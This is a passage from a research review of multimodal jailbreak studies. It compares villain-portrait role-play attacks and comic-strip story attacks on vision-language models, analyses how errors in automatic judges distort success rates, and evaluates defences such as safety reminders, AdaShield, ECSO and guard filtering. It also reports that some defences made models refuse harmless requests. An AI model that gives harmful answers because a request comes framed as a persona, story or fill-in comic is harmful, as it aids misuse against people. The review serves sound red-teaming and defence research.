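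| LLaVA-v1.6 | 38.00 | 27.50 | 18.25 | 32.75 | 30.00 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 29.50 | 19.25 | 18.25 | 26.75 | 21.75 |
| OmniLMM-12B | 31.25 | 28.00 | 20.25 | 19.00 | 30.00 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 28.25 | 19.00 | 9.75 | 24.75 | 12.25 |

Replacing the portrait with a harmless one lowered the success rate by 15.1 points on average, and replacing the description lowered it by 8.3. The portrait swap had the larger effect in all four models, which suggests that the portrait contributed more to the persona than the description.

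However, every model gave fewer harmful answers with a harmless portrait than with no portrait, so a harmless portrait is not a neutral substitute. Removing the original portrait accounted for 8.3 of the 15.1 points, and adding a harmless one accounted for the other 6.8. A kind face beside a villain's description may make the character less convincing or lead the model to play a better-behaved one. This fits the difference Lu and colleagues found between models playing an angel and a demon.

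The description had a less consistent effect. Removing it lowered OmniLMM's rate by 12.25 points, but replacing it with a harmless one lowered the rate by only 1.25. The content of the description seems to have mattered little for this model, but its presence did matter, perhaps because the typed text made less sense without one. InternVL showed the reverse pattern, as its rate fell by 3.5 points without a description and by 16 with a harmless one.

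The version without a portrait also helps separate the changes that the main subtraction combined. It used the same kinds of words as the text persona but put the description and the request in the image. Moving them there changed the success rate by +2.75 points for LLaVA, +16.75 for Qwen, −0.25 for OmniLMM and −8.5 for InternVL. Adding the portrait then raised it by 10.5, 10.25, 3.25 and 9.25 points respectively.

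InternVL's near-zero difference between the image and text personas thus seems to combine two opposite effects, with the move of the words into the image weakening the attack and the portrait making up for this. Moving the words into the image clearly helped the attack only in Qwen. Qwen was also the only open model that gave more harmful answers on both test sets when the request alone was moved into an image, as one would expect if a typed role-play instruction works best where refusal is weaker for images.

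The portrait's effect is therefore more consistent than the main results suggest, though some of these differences are also within the range of chance. It is less clear that the portrait works by conveying a persona. Ma and colleagues designed each character to suit a particular request, so a portrait could also show what the request was about. In a controlled test of other image jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues shuffled the generated scenes among the requests so that they no longer matched. This lowered the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by about 12 points, but for the other models the effect was undetectable or hard to interpret.

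In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the character did not have to match the request closely. On LLaVA, one character used for every request succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 38% for characters designed for each request. That comparison is biased towards the single character, because the researchers had chosen it from several candidates for its success on LLaVA. On the other models, for which it had not been chosen, the same character succeeded about as often as the tailored ones, with rates of 33% on Qwen, 24.5% on OmniLMM and 28.25% on InternVL. A generally disreputable character seems to be enough, so the portrait probably does more than illustrate the request.

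This result is compatible with the persona-modality study, in which a portrait alone usually conveyed a character less well than text, because the two studies required different things of the portrait. To sound like a 35-year-old chef from Paris, a model has to recognise several specific facts, while a jailbreak may only require it to recognise that the person looks like a criminal. A model could therefore pick up enough from a portrait to become more compliant without playing the character well.

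A portrait of a villain may also be less likely than a written description to trigger refusal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that, in ten models, refusal depended mainly on the typed request. When the typed text was neutral, the models refused 10% to 93% of the time with pictures of harmful scenes and 61% to 100% of the time with images containing harmful text. The study did not test characters, so this is only a possible explanation for the portrait's larger effect, and it assumes that portraits work like pictures of harmful scenes.

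Ma and colleagues did not test a harmless portrait with a harmless description, which would show how much of the attack's success comes from the role-play instructions and the written request when the character is innocent. When they added a pictured character to FigStep, its success rate rose by 9.5 points on LLaVA but only 2.25 to 3 points on the other three models. A character may add little when the typed instructions are already effective.

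### How reliable the results are

Ma and colleagues report different results for some of the same conditions in different tables. OmniLMM's success rate with the image persona on RedTeam-2K is 28.5% in the main results and 31.25% in the ablation. InternVL's is 28.25% in the main results and 24.5% in the baseline for the tests of defences. These gaps of 2.75 and 3.75 points are larger than either model's difference between the image and text personas. Using the second figure for each model changes OmniLMM's difference from +0.25 to +3 points and InternVL's from +0.75 to −3.

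The success rates also depend on automatic judges. Ma and colleagues noticed that Llama Guard marked some answers as harmful when they only repeated the request or described the character in the image, and added the second judge to exclude these. But an answer written in a villain's voice could still pass both tests with a feeble attempt at the task. This would inflate the success rates for role play more than for plain requests. It would affect the comparison between the two personas less, unless models describe a character more vividly when they can see a portrait. Labelling answers from both conditions by hand would settle this.

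The choice of judge can matter as much as the difference under study. Chen and colleagues found that success rates varied by about 10 points between judges, which is larger than five of the nine differences in the main table. Judge errors cancel out in a subtraction only if they are equally common in both conditions.

Even the layout of an image can affect the result. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of one attack that differed in padding and borders, and the success rates on Gemma 3 4B were 19 points apart. The figure is uncertain because they tested only one answer per request, but it is as large as the biggest drop in the portrait and description experiments. Removing a portrait also changes an image's layout. Chen and colleagues attribute an effect to one feature of an image only if no other measured feature changed. Ma and colleagues' main comparison does not meet this standard,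 because the image persona differs from the text persona in several ways.

An attack's success rate can also fall when a model refuses less often, if the model misunderstands more of the requests. When Azulay and colleagues posed harmful requests as riddles, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 37.9% of the text versions and 25.8% of the image versions. But it fully complied with 22.2% of the text versions and only 5.4% of the image versions, because it misunderstood the images much more often. A similar effect could make a pictured character look less effective in a model that reads images poorly, and more effective in a later model that reads them better but is no less safe. Ma and colleagues expected the attack to work less well on models that were poor at following instructions or understanding images.

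### Tests on newer models

In *JPRO*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) reran Visual-RolePlay on six newer models as a baseline for a different attack. They used all 2,000 requests in RedTeam-2K and 200 from HarmBench. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only the top grade counted as a success. The table gives the RedTeam-2K results as percentages.

| Model | Plain text | Typographic image | Image persona |
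|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 13.35 | 23.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.10 | 17.95 | 18.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.65 | 13.00 | 19.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.25 | 17.30 | 36.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.30 | 9.75 | 35.95 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.75 | 8.45 | 32.40 |

The attack still worked on these models. Compared with the typographic image, the image persona raised the success rate by 20 to 26 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two open models, and by 7 to 10 points on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On GPT-4o mini, the rise still depended heavily on the choice of requests, with less than a point on RedTeam-2K but 14 points on HarmBench.

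Zhou and colleagues found that the combination of character, portrait and role-play instructions works better than an image containing only the request. However, they did not test a text persona, so it is unclear how much of that effect would remain if the character were typed. GPT-4.1 might comply just as often with a text persona, as InternVL roughly did in 2024, or much less often, as Qwen did.

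Other recent studies do not fill this gap. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists role play among the strategies it covers, but Visual-RolePlay is not one of the 13 attacks in its experiments. Its results do show that applying the 2024 rates to newer models would be risky. FigStep succeeded on 4.2% of requests to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but on 51.3% to the open model GLM-4.1V. Chen and colleagues' test of which image properties matter did not include a persona attack either. The comic-strip experiments on GPT-5.1 and other models included characters but also added a story.

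No one appears to have published a replication of the key comparison, image persona against text persona, on a model released in 2025 or 2026. A clean version would place the character and the request independently in text or in an image, with an image attached in every condition. Each of the four combinations could be tested with a disreputable portrait, a harmless one or none, in the same layout. This would show whether the portrait still has an effect, which was 3 to 10 points in the four older models, and whether that effect depends on where the request is written.

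## Separating the picture from the story

A pictured character usually comes with some story, even if it is only a line about who the person is, and a model may respond to that story more than to the picture. Comic strips make the two easier to separate because an experimenter can tell the same story in words alone.

Tan and colleagues' comic strips form a benchmark called ComicJailbreak, with 1,167 three-panel comics made from 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The comics use five templates, each for a different kind of writing, such as an article, a speech or computer code. Each comic shows the request as a short phrase, and the model is left to finish the story. The harmless requests use the same templates, so the benchmark can also show whether comics change how often a model refuses in general.

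The researchers tested six commercial and 14 open models, and compared the comics with three other conditions: the request in plain text, a text-only jailbreak from 2024 that combines a role with rules against refusing, and the request written over an unrelated picture. The last condition tests whether writing in an image is enough by itself. The table gives attack success rates for eight of the models as percentages. The unrelated-picture column is an average over three pictures, and the last column is the ensembled rate across all of a request's comics.

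| Model | Plain text | Unrelated picture | Text jailbreak | Best single template | Any comic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5 | 4.2 | 86.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 3.7 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 29.0 | 9.2 | 21.0 | 78.5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 19.0 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 26.0 | 39.0 |
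| Gemma 3 27B | 19.0 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 72.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 86.0 |

The GPT-5 models were much more resistant than the rest. Ensembled rates on the 14 open models ranged from 77.5% to 95%, close to those on the Gemini models. Neither size nor extra reasoning reliably helped. GPT-5 mini was more resistant than GPT-5, and the versions of Qwen3-VL that reason before answering did about as badly as those that don't.

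Writing the request over an unrelated picture usually worked less well than typing it. Only the three Llama models gave harmful answers to more than 10.5% of requests in this condition. The comics' success therefore depends on more than putting words in an image. The comics also worked on some models that resisted the text jailbreak, such as Qwen3.5 9B. Developers may have trained newer models against that well-known prompt without making them refuse reliably in other fictional settings.

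### Giving every condition the same number of tries

Part of the gap between the first and last columns comes from the extra tries, since the comics get up to five per request and plain text only one. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, showed how much repeated tries can raise the rate of harmful answers. They took 160 plain requests from an earlier evaluation, in which Llama 2 7B Chat had answered 31% harmfully with one try each. When they sampled 50 answers per request, with more random sampling, at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier evaluation had scored 88%, also with about 50 tries. Most of its apparent advantage over plain requests could therefore have come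 from the number of tries, although the two studies used different judges.

Tan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on three of the open models. In the no-story condition, they typed only the short phrase that each comic would have shown. In the text-story condition, they described the comic in words. Both conditions had the same number of versions per request as the comics, so the ensembled rates are comparable. The table shows these rates and the single-try rate for plain text as percentages.

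| Model | Plain text, one try | No story | Text story | Picture story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.5 | 43.0 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 23.0 | 39.0 | 65.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.0 | 14.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |

On Gemma, the comics score 69.5 points higher than plain text, but 23.5 of those points also appear when the model gets several short versions of the request with no story. The same is true of 16 of the 63 points for Llama and 9.5 of the 85 for Qwen. Some of the gain from the short versions may be due to the rewording rather than the extra tries.

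### How much the story and the picture each add

The remaining increase divides into two steps:

picture story − no story = (text story − no story) + (picture story − text story)

For Qwen, this gives 75.5 = 73 + 2.5, so the story accounts for 97% of the increase and the picture for 3%. For Llama, it gives 47 = 26.5 + 20.5, so the story accounts for 56% and the picture for 44%. For Gemma, it gives 46 = 53 − 7, so the text story alone produced more than the total increase, and drawing it reduced the effect.

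However, ensembled rates are a poor measure of the second step. When the text story already succeeds on 87.5% of requests, the picture can add at most 12.5 percentage points. The average success rate of the five individual templates leaves more room for a difference.

| Model | No story | Text story | Picture story | Share due to story | Share due to picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.3 | 62.7 | 57.0 | 116% | −16% |
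| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 16.6 | 26.6 | 39.2 | 44% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.5 | 38.2 | 48.0 | 77% | 23% |

On this scale, the picture matters more than the story for Llama, and the picture's share of the increase for Qwen is no longer negligible. The story still accounts for most of the increase in the other two models. It raised the average rate in all three models, while the picture raised it in two.

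The picture's contribution also depended on the template. With the social media template, drawing the story raised Llama's rate by 48 points and Qwen's by 24.5. With the instructions template, it raised Llama's by 5 and lowered Qwen's by 9.5. Each template had only 200 requests, so differences of up to about 10 points could be due to chance, but the largest gains are much larger than that. The picture's average share could be much larger or smaller with a different set of templates.

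The picture may also have a different effect when there is no story. Writing the request over an unrelated picture lowered the success rate by 17 points on Gemma, 4 on Llama and 3 on Qwen, compared with plain text. With a story, moving from text to pictures lowered the average rate by 6 points on Gemma and raised it by 13 on Llama and 10 on Qwen. In all three models, the picture's effect was more favourable to the attack when it told a story. An unrelated picture is only a rough substitute for a comic without a story, but the pattern suggests that the effects of the picture and the story don't simply add up, in which case no single percentage can describe the picture's share of the attack's success.

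Stories also changed how models treated harmless requests. Gemma refused an average of 8.4% of these without a story, 1.6% with a text story and none with a comic. Qwen's rates were 13.2%, 3.8% and 1.4%. These two models became less likely to refuse any request, which is a different failure from mistaking a harmful request for a harmless one. Gemma also added disclaimers to many of its harmful answers to text stories, so it had apparently recognised the harm. In Llama, by contrast, the text story raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.8% to 9.8%, but also led to more harmful answers.

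### What the word "story" covers

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their comics combine a visual story, a persona and a request to complete something unfinished. The no-story condition removed all three at once, so the share attributed to the story reflects their combined effect, and the plot may account for only a small part of it.

The plot hardly seems to matter. Removing either the first or the second panel changed the ensembled success rates by between −2.5 and +6 points. The researchers concluded that the request and the invitation to complete the comic account for most of the success. But they removed only one panel at a time, so the model always had some story to continue.

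The persona is also more complicated than in Visual-RolePlay, where the model speaks as the disreputable character. In the comics, the model plays a writer who describes the character on the page. The features that Danilov and colleagues compared suggest that writing about a character takes a model further from its assistant persona than playing one does. If so, that could make a comic weaken refusal more than ordinary role play. A comic might also work because writing unpleasant things is a normal part of a writer's job. The success rates fit both explanations.

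Other attacks based on stories leave the same question open. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, report an average success rate of 71.3% on 26 models using stories in text alone, so a story can work without a picture. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Comics for Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Structured Visual Storytelling*, report 83.5% on 11 models with longer comics, and attribute much of this to weaker safety training on images. They did not test the same stories as text, so their results can't separate the effect of the images from that of the stories.

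### A factorial benchmark without a pictured character

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several factors, so that each factor's effect can be measured with the others held constant. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one on 16 models in *MMJailBench*. They combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing them, five kinds of relevant picture and two ways of presenting the instructions (as typed text or as writing in an image). This gave 16,320 inputs per model.

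The framing had the largest effect. Averaged over the 16 models, requests in a fictional story succeeded 64% of the time, requests to fill in a structured outline 60%, and requests telling the model to take on a system identity only 23%. A story and an outline can evidently each work without the other. The system-identity result is weaker evidence about fictional characters, because a system identity is a different kind of persona from a swindler or a comic writer.

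The more resistant models gave harmful answers more often to requests to complete an outline than to stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers to 32% of the outline requests and 10% of the stories, and GPT-5 did so for 9% and 0.4%. Kimi K2.5 was more vulnerable to stories, at 59% compared with 21% for outline requests. A comic that contains both a story and an outline to complete could therefore get harmful answers from different models for different reasons.

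Adding a relevant picture raised the average success rate from 34.8% to between 43.2% and 47.7%, depending on the type of picture, while a blank image raised it only to 37.0%. But writing the instructions in an image instead of typing them lowered the rate from 50.7% to 40.6%. When Wang and colleagues excluded answers that misunderstood the request, the rate still fell from 50.9% to 42.3%, so misreading explains little of the drop. A comic supplies relevant pictures but also puts the request in an image, so drawing the story could raise or lower the rate overall. That may be why it raised the rate on Llama and lowered it on Gemma.

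MMJailBench does not settle the question about comics because it tests its six framings separately. No input combines a story with an outline to complete, or either of them with an assigned identity. The pictures of professionals are the closest to a pictured persona, and they raised the success rate by 6.6 points compared with a blank image. But they illustrate a role relevant to the request, and the model is not told to speak as the person shown.

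### An experiment that would separate the parts

A suitable design would treat persona, story, completion and visual form as four separate factors with two settings each.

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The model answers as its default assistant | The model answers as a fictional character |
| Story | The request stands alone | The request is part of a plot |
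| Completion | The user asks for the answer directly | The user asks the model to fill a gap |
| Visual form | All the content is typed, beside a blank image | The same content is in an image |

This gives 16 conditions. Every request should be tried once in each, so that no condition benefits from extra attempts. Using 200 harmful requests and 200 matched harmless ones would take 6,400 answers per model, fewer than half as many as MMJailBench. Each condition should also use several characters and plots, because a single story is a poor guide to stories in general. GPT-5, for example, gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the stories in MMJailBench but to as many as 19% with one of the comic templates.

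The effect of the story would be the average difference between the eight conditions that have one and the eight otherwise identical conditions that don't. With 1,600 harmful requests on each side, chance would blur this estimate by roughly 3.5 points. The design would also show whether two factors strengthen each other. For the story and the picture, this interaction is

(picture story − text story) − (picture without story − text without story)

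A positive interaction would mean that the picture helps the attack more when there is also a story, as the rough comparison on Gemma, Llama and Qwen suggests. Chance would add about 7 points of uncertainty to the estimate, so the experiment would need more requests to detect a small interaction.

The explanations for persona jailbreaks predict different results. If a model stops refusing because it predicts what a character would say, a disreputable persona should raise the success rate even when the user asks directly and there is no plot. If the main cause is the conflict between refusing and following instructions, the completion factor should have a large effect even when the model answers as its default assistant. If images weaken refusal regardless of what they show, the visual form should matter in all eight pairs of conditions. If images weaken refusal mainly by making a story vivid,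 the visual form should matter mostly in the four pairs that include a story.

The visual form would still change two things at once, because it moves both the character and the request into the image. A follow-up could move each one separately, but would only need to do so for models that the visual form clearly affects.

### How judge errors affect the rates

Automatic judges produced all the success rates for the comics. Tan and colleagues used three judges and counted an answer as harmful if at least two classified it that way. To check this method, they had people label 2,869 answers. Two people read each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

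| Type of request | Harmless answers that the judges flagged | Harmful answers that the judges missed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Harmless | 23.4% | 42.2% |

The harmless requests produced 1,435 of these answers. People found 45 of them harmful. The judges flagged 352, but only 26 of those flags were correct, and they missed the other 19 harmful answers. Many of the false alarms seem to come from sensitive words in otherwise innocent answers.

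Attack success rates use harmful requests, for which the judges did better. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how their errors change a measured rate:

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here t is the share of harmful answers that the judges catch, and f is the share of harmless answers that they wrongly flag. The audit gives t = 0.817 and f = 0.10 for harmful requests. With these values, the errors cancel out at a rate of about 35%. The judges overstate rates below this and understate rates above it, so conditions look more alike than they are. Correcting for this would change Gemma's average rate from 22.3% to about 17% without a story, and from 62.7% to about 73% with a text story.

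This correction assumes that the judges make errors equally often in every condition, which cannot be true. If they wrongly flagged 10% of all harmless answers, no condition could score below 10%, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 2.2% with unrelated pictures. Refusals are easy to judge, so the false alarms must occur mostly in conditions where models usually answer. These include the story conditions, where a harmless text may have an alarming title. Tan and colleagues labelled answers from every type of attack but published the error rates only by type of request, so the size of this bias is unknown, and it could be large. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is 80% accurate on two equally unsafe systems but scores one at 46% and the other at 60%, because it makes different kinds of errors on each.

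Ensembled rates also accumulate false alarms. If the judges wrongly flag 3% of harmless answers, a request with five harmless answers has a 14% chance of counting as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that an attack making up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared on one model, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The study also found that judges were barely better than chance, but people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged. This left out the obvious refusals, which are the easiest to judge.

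Some judges instead tend to miss successful attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the automatic judges agreed with people on 89% of 600 answers and rarely flagged a harmless one, but they missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. A published attack rate can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the judge, the attack and the model.

Some requests in attack tests are also barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden political requests from the evaluation they re-examined, and concluded that answering only one of them would clearly break the developer's policy. Judges are probably less reliable on such requests, as they were on the harmless ones in the comic audit.

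Judge errors threaten the estimate of the picture's effect much more than that of the story's. For false alarms to explain the text story's whole effect on Gemma, the judges would have to wrongly flag about 59% of the harmless answers to it, almost six times the audit's average false-alarm rate for harmful requests. For Llama, the model in which the picture mattered most, false-alarm rates of about 26% for comics and 10% for text stories would explain the picture's whole effect on the average rate. The judges' error rate on harmless requests was nearly that high.

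## Defences that inspect the input or the answer

The automatic judges that score jailbreak tests can also serve as a defence if a service runs one on every answer before the user sees it. Other defences act earlier, for example by warning the model about harmful content, replacing the image with a caption or screening the words in the image. None of these defences directly changes the persona the model has adopted, so their success against a pictured character depends on what they examine and whether the character can influence the check.

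### Warnings about harmful content

The simplest defence is a safety reminder in the system prompt. Ma and colleagues tested one that told the model to watch for malicious content in the image and the text, and to refuse requests that violated safety policy. They tried it against Visual-RolePlay, FigStep and a keyword-image attack. The keyword-image attack puts the harmful keyword on a picture of the request's subject and omits it from the typed question. The table gives attack success rates on RedTeam-2K as percentages, first without the reminder and then with it.

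| Model | Keyword image | FigStep | Image persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 20.5 → 1.75 | 15 → 4.25 | 38 → 30 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 16.75 → 1.75 | 20.5 → 12.5 | 29.5 → 23.5 |
| OmniLMM-12B | 16 → 13.5 | 22.25 → 16.5 | 28.5 → 19.75 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 13 → 1 | 22 → 8 | 24.5 → 23.75 |

On LLaVA, the reminder cut the success rate of the keyword-image attack by 91%, but that of the persona attack by only 21%. Across the four models, the average success rate fell by 73% for keyword images, 48% for FigStep and 20% for the persona. On OmniLMM, however, the reminder worked better against the persona than against keyword images. On InternVL, the persona attack succeeded on three fewer requests out of 400 with the reminder.

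A reminder to look for harm should help most when the model would otherwise overlook it. In the keyword-image attack, the typed question looks innocent, and the model has to connect it with the word in the picture. Visual-RolePlay prints the whole request in plain language, so the harm is easier to notice. The text experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest that role play weakens a model's response to harm more than its ability to detect it, and a reminder to look for harm does not address that.

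The reminder also competes with other instructions. It is general, while the typed role-play instructions specify what the answer should contain. FigStep also instructs the model to complete something in a set format, and its success rate fell by an intermediate amount, as expected if such instructions compete with the reminder. If the model is predicting what a swindler would say, a rule against harmful answers may have little effect, because a swindler would ignore it.

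The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Ma and colleagues did not try the reminder against the same persona in text, so it is unclear whether the picture helped the persona remain effective despite the reminder. Their reminder also did not mention roles, and a version stating that the safety rules apply to every character would be an easy test. They did not measure how many harmless requests the reminder caused the models to refuse.

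### AdaShield and the cost of stronger warnings

AdaShield (2024) adds a more detailed warning to the user's request. The fixed version instructs the model to examine both the image and the text, refuse if it finds harmful intent and otherwise answer normally. In the adaptive version, as *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes it, a second model repeatedly rewrites the warning using a small set of harmful examples, producing a pool of warnings for different kinds of attack. For each new input, the system picks a warning from the pool by similarity, or can add none if the input does not resemble the harmful examples.

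In *MMJ-Bench* (2024), the fixed warning reduced the average success rate of attacks from MM-SafetyBench from 22.2% to 3.5% on six models, and the adaptive version reduced it to 2.0%, so most of the benefit on this benchmark came from having any warning at all. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) cite larger reductions from the original AdaShield tests, such as from 85.2% to 0% for FigStep on CogVLM.

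Those original tests detected refusals by searching answers for standard phrases such as apologies. Guo and colleagues showed that this method can easily give wrong results. When they told InternVL2 to apologise after answering each question, its measured attack success rate fell, even though they had not told it to withhold the answer. They also found that phrase matching and Llama Guard agreed about as often as they would by chance. With AdaShield's fixed warning, models often refused harmless requests, including requests to describe an ordinary picture.

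Tan and colleagues tested Attack-as-Defense (AsD) and the fixed version of AdaShield on their comics. AsD combines a safety prompt with small changes to the image meant to trigger the model's safety behaviour. Both greatly reduced attack success on several open models. On the two large Qwen3-VL models, for example, the ensembled attack success rate fell by more than 80% from its undefended level of about 90%. The Gemini models remained considerably more vulnerable, especially Gemini 3 Pro Preview. AsD often reduced attack success slightly more than AdaShield, and AdaShield generally caused more refusals of harmless requests.

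With these defences, refusals of harmless requests rose by more than 80 percentage points on five open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Some smaller models refused a comic about how to introduce oneself. The 80-point figure is based on an ensembled rate, which counts a request as refused if the model refuses any of its comics. If a model refused each of five comics independently 30% of the time, the ensembled rate would be 83%. A user who sends one harmless comic would therefore be refused less often than the figure suggests, but still often enough to make the model annoying to use.

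The name AdaShield can also refer to simplified versions of the defence. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026), an audit of phrase-based scoring, used its own fixed warning without the pool or the selection step. Its results, like those of Tan and colleagues, therefore don't measure how well the adaptive version works. That version might cause fewer refusals of harmless comics by omitting the warning, but harmless and harmful comics look much alike, so selection by similarity could still make mistakes.

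### Having the model check its own answer

A model can also examine its answer after writing it. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, introduced a method of this kind called ECSO, which works in four steps:

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The model judges whether its answer is harmful. If it judges the answer safe, the user receives it unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a caption of the image that includes the details relevant to the request.
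4. The model answers again using the caption instead of the image, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

ECSO relies on models being safer without images and better at recognising harmful answers than at avoiding them. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly judged more than 95% of 1,000 answers. On MM-SafetyBench images containing text, ECSO raised this model's share of harmless answers by 37.6 percentage points, to 86.4%. (The paper prints a starting average of 32.1%, but its results for the eight types of harm average 48.8%, which matches the reported gain.) Part of the improvement probably comes from the instruction to be harmless, since only 81.9% of answers were harmless when the model received the original requests as text alone.

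In Ma and colleagues' tests, ECSO was less effective against a pictured character than against keyword images. It halved the average success rate of keyword images, from 16.6% to 8.3%, but reduced the persona's only from 30.1% to 25.6%. FigStep's rate fell by a similar proportion to the persona's, from 19.9% to 17.1%, so the character may not be the main reason for the weak result.

Captioning is a limited defence here because it turns a persona in an image into a persona in text. The typed role-play instructions remain, and the caption may repeat the character's description. On LLaVA, the text persona succeeded on 24.75% of requests without any image content, so removing the picture could not be expected to stop the attack. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the text persona succeeded on only 2.5% of requests, but the image persona still succeeded on 23.75% with ECSO. The model probably judged many of its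 harmful answers to be safe, so the captioning step never began.

In self-reflection, which uses no caption, the model answers and is then prompted separately to say whether its answer was harmful and to rewrite it safely. When Tan and colleagues combined both tasks in one prompt, smaller models often identified the answer as harmful but repeated it. With separate prompts, the comics' ensembled success rate fell from 89% to 13.5% on Gemma 3 12B, from 86% to 54% on Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and from 90% to 68% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

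The result for Gemma suggests that a model can judge its own answer outside the story when asked to. But the check also raised Gemma's ensembled refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 54%. Llama's rate rose from 13% to 27%, and Qwen's stayed at 6%. Tan and colleagues describe self-reflection as having minimal effect on harmless requests, which is true of Qwen but not of Gemma. They counted refusals by looking for set phrases in the first sentence, so some of Gemma's extra refusals may be rewritten answers that began with an apology.

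### ECSO on newer models

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, tested ECSO on newer models with harmful requests disguised as computer code or formal logic. ECSO had almost no effect without an image. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave harmful answers to 83% of the code requests both with and without ECSO. When the researchers attached an irrelevant image, the rate was 84% without ECSO and 10% with it. A blank canvas worked nearly as well, so the researchers suggest that ECSO rechecks safety only when an image is present.

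If so, ECSO would probably do little against a persona described only in text. This limit does not apply to a character shown in an image, but the study did not test personas.

The image itself caused most of the needless refusals, as in the earlier blank-canvas experiments. It raised Flash-Lite's refusal rate on harmless requests from 11% to 78%, while ECSO added at most 7 percentage points on any model. To avoid these refusals, Zhang, Guan and colleagues attached the image only when a separate model flagged a request as disguised. This kept Flash-Lite's refusal rate on harmless requests at 11% and cut the code attack's success rate from 89% to 10%. However, the separate model flagged only 12% to 16% of the requests disguised as logic, so that attack's success rate fell only from 49% to 42%.

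### Extracting and filtering the text in images

A service can also screen requests with a separate safety classifier, often called a guard, before the model answers. Many guards read only text, so they miss a request written in an image. To catch these requests, the service can transcribe the image first and have the guard check the transcript.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, measured how much transcription helps text-only guards. In their system, the multimodal model transcribes any writing in the image and describes the rest in one sentence. It then restates the request in plain language for the guard. Text-only guards blocked none of the harmful requests in images without these steps and 67% to 90% with them.

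The guards differed greatly in how many harmless requests they blocked. In a test that gave them the raw transcript, LlamaGuard-3's block rate rose by 70 percentage points for harmful image requests and 9 points for harmless ones. WildGuard's rose by 84 and 69 points. The harmless requests came from a benchmark designed to provoke over-refusal, so ordinary users would probably have fewer harmless requests blocked.

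The defences lost much of their effect when an attacker could choose among eleven ways of disguising a request. Without a defence, at least one of these succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When WildGuard screened the plain-language version, the attacker still succeeded on 68%. Screening the transcript as well reduced this to 43%, but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 25.8% without any defence to 83.3%. With LlamaGuard-3, 49% of harmful requests succeeded, but only 35.5% of harmless ones were refused. ECSO left the attacker's success rate almost unchanged at 86%.

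None of the eleven attacks used a persona. Visual-RolePlay should be relatively easy for such a filter to catch, because the transcript would contain the whole request in plain language, and the guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in that form. The guard is also a separate model that nobody has asked to play the character. Comics may be harder, since the image contains only a short phrase and the harm can depend on what the model writes next.

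Guo and colleagues tried a simpler filter, in which a text-only language model judges the typed request, with or without a caption of the image. They found that it caused less over-refusal than the defences they criticised. But a filter that checks only the typed text would miss a request written in the image, and one that also uses a caption depends on the caption's accuracy.

### Classifying the answer

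An output classifier checks the model's answer for harm. Azulay and colleagues tested this on one of their visual jailbreaks, which spells out the request in symbols and provides a key. Neither the symbols nor the typed instructions look harmful on their own, but the model answers in ordinary language. Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a very small guard model, flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals.

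The same approach should work for personas. Instructions for a fraud are much the same whether the model learned about the swindler from a portrait, a caption or a typed biography. The classifier does not need to reconstruct the character or work out which part of the input weakened refusal. If an attack succeeds at rate a without the classifier, and the classifier misses a share m of the harmful answers, then

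remaining attack success = a × m

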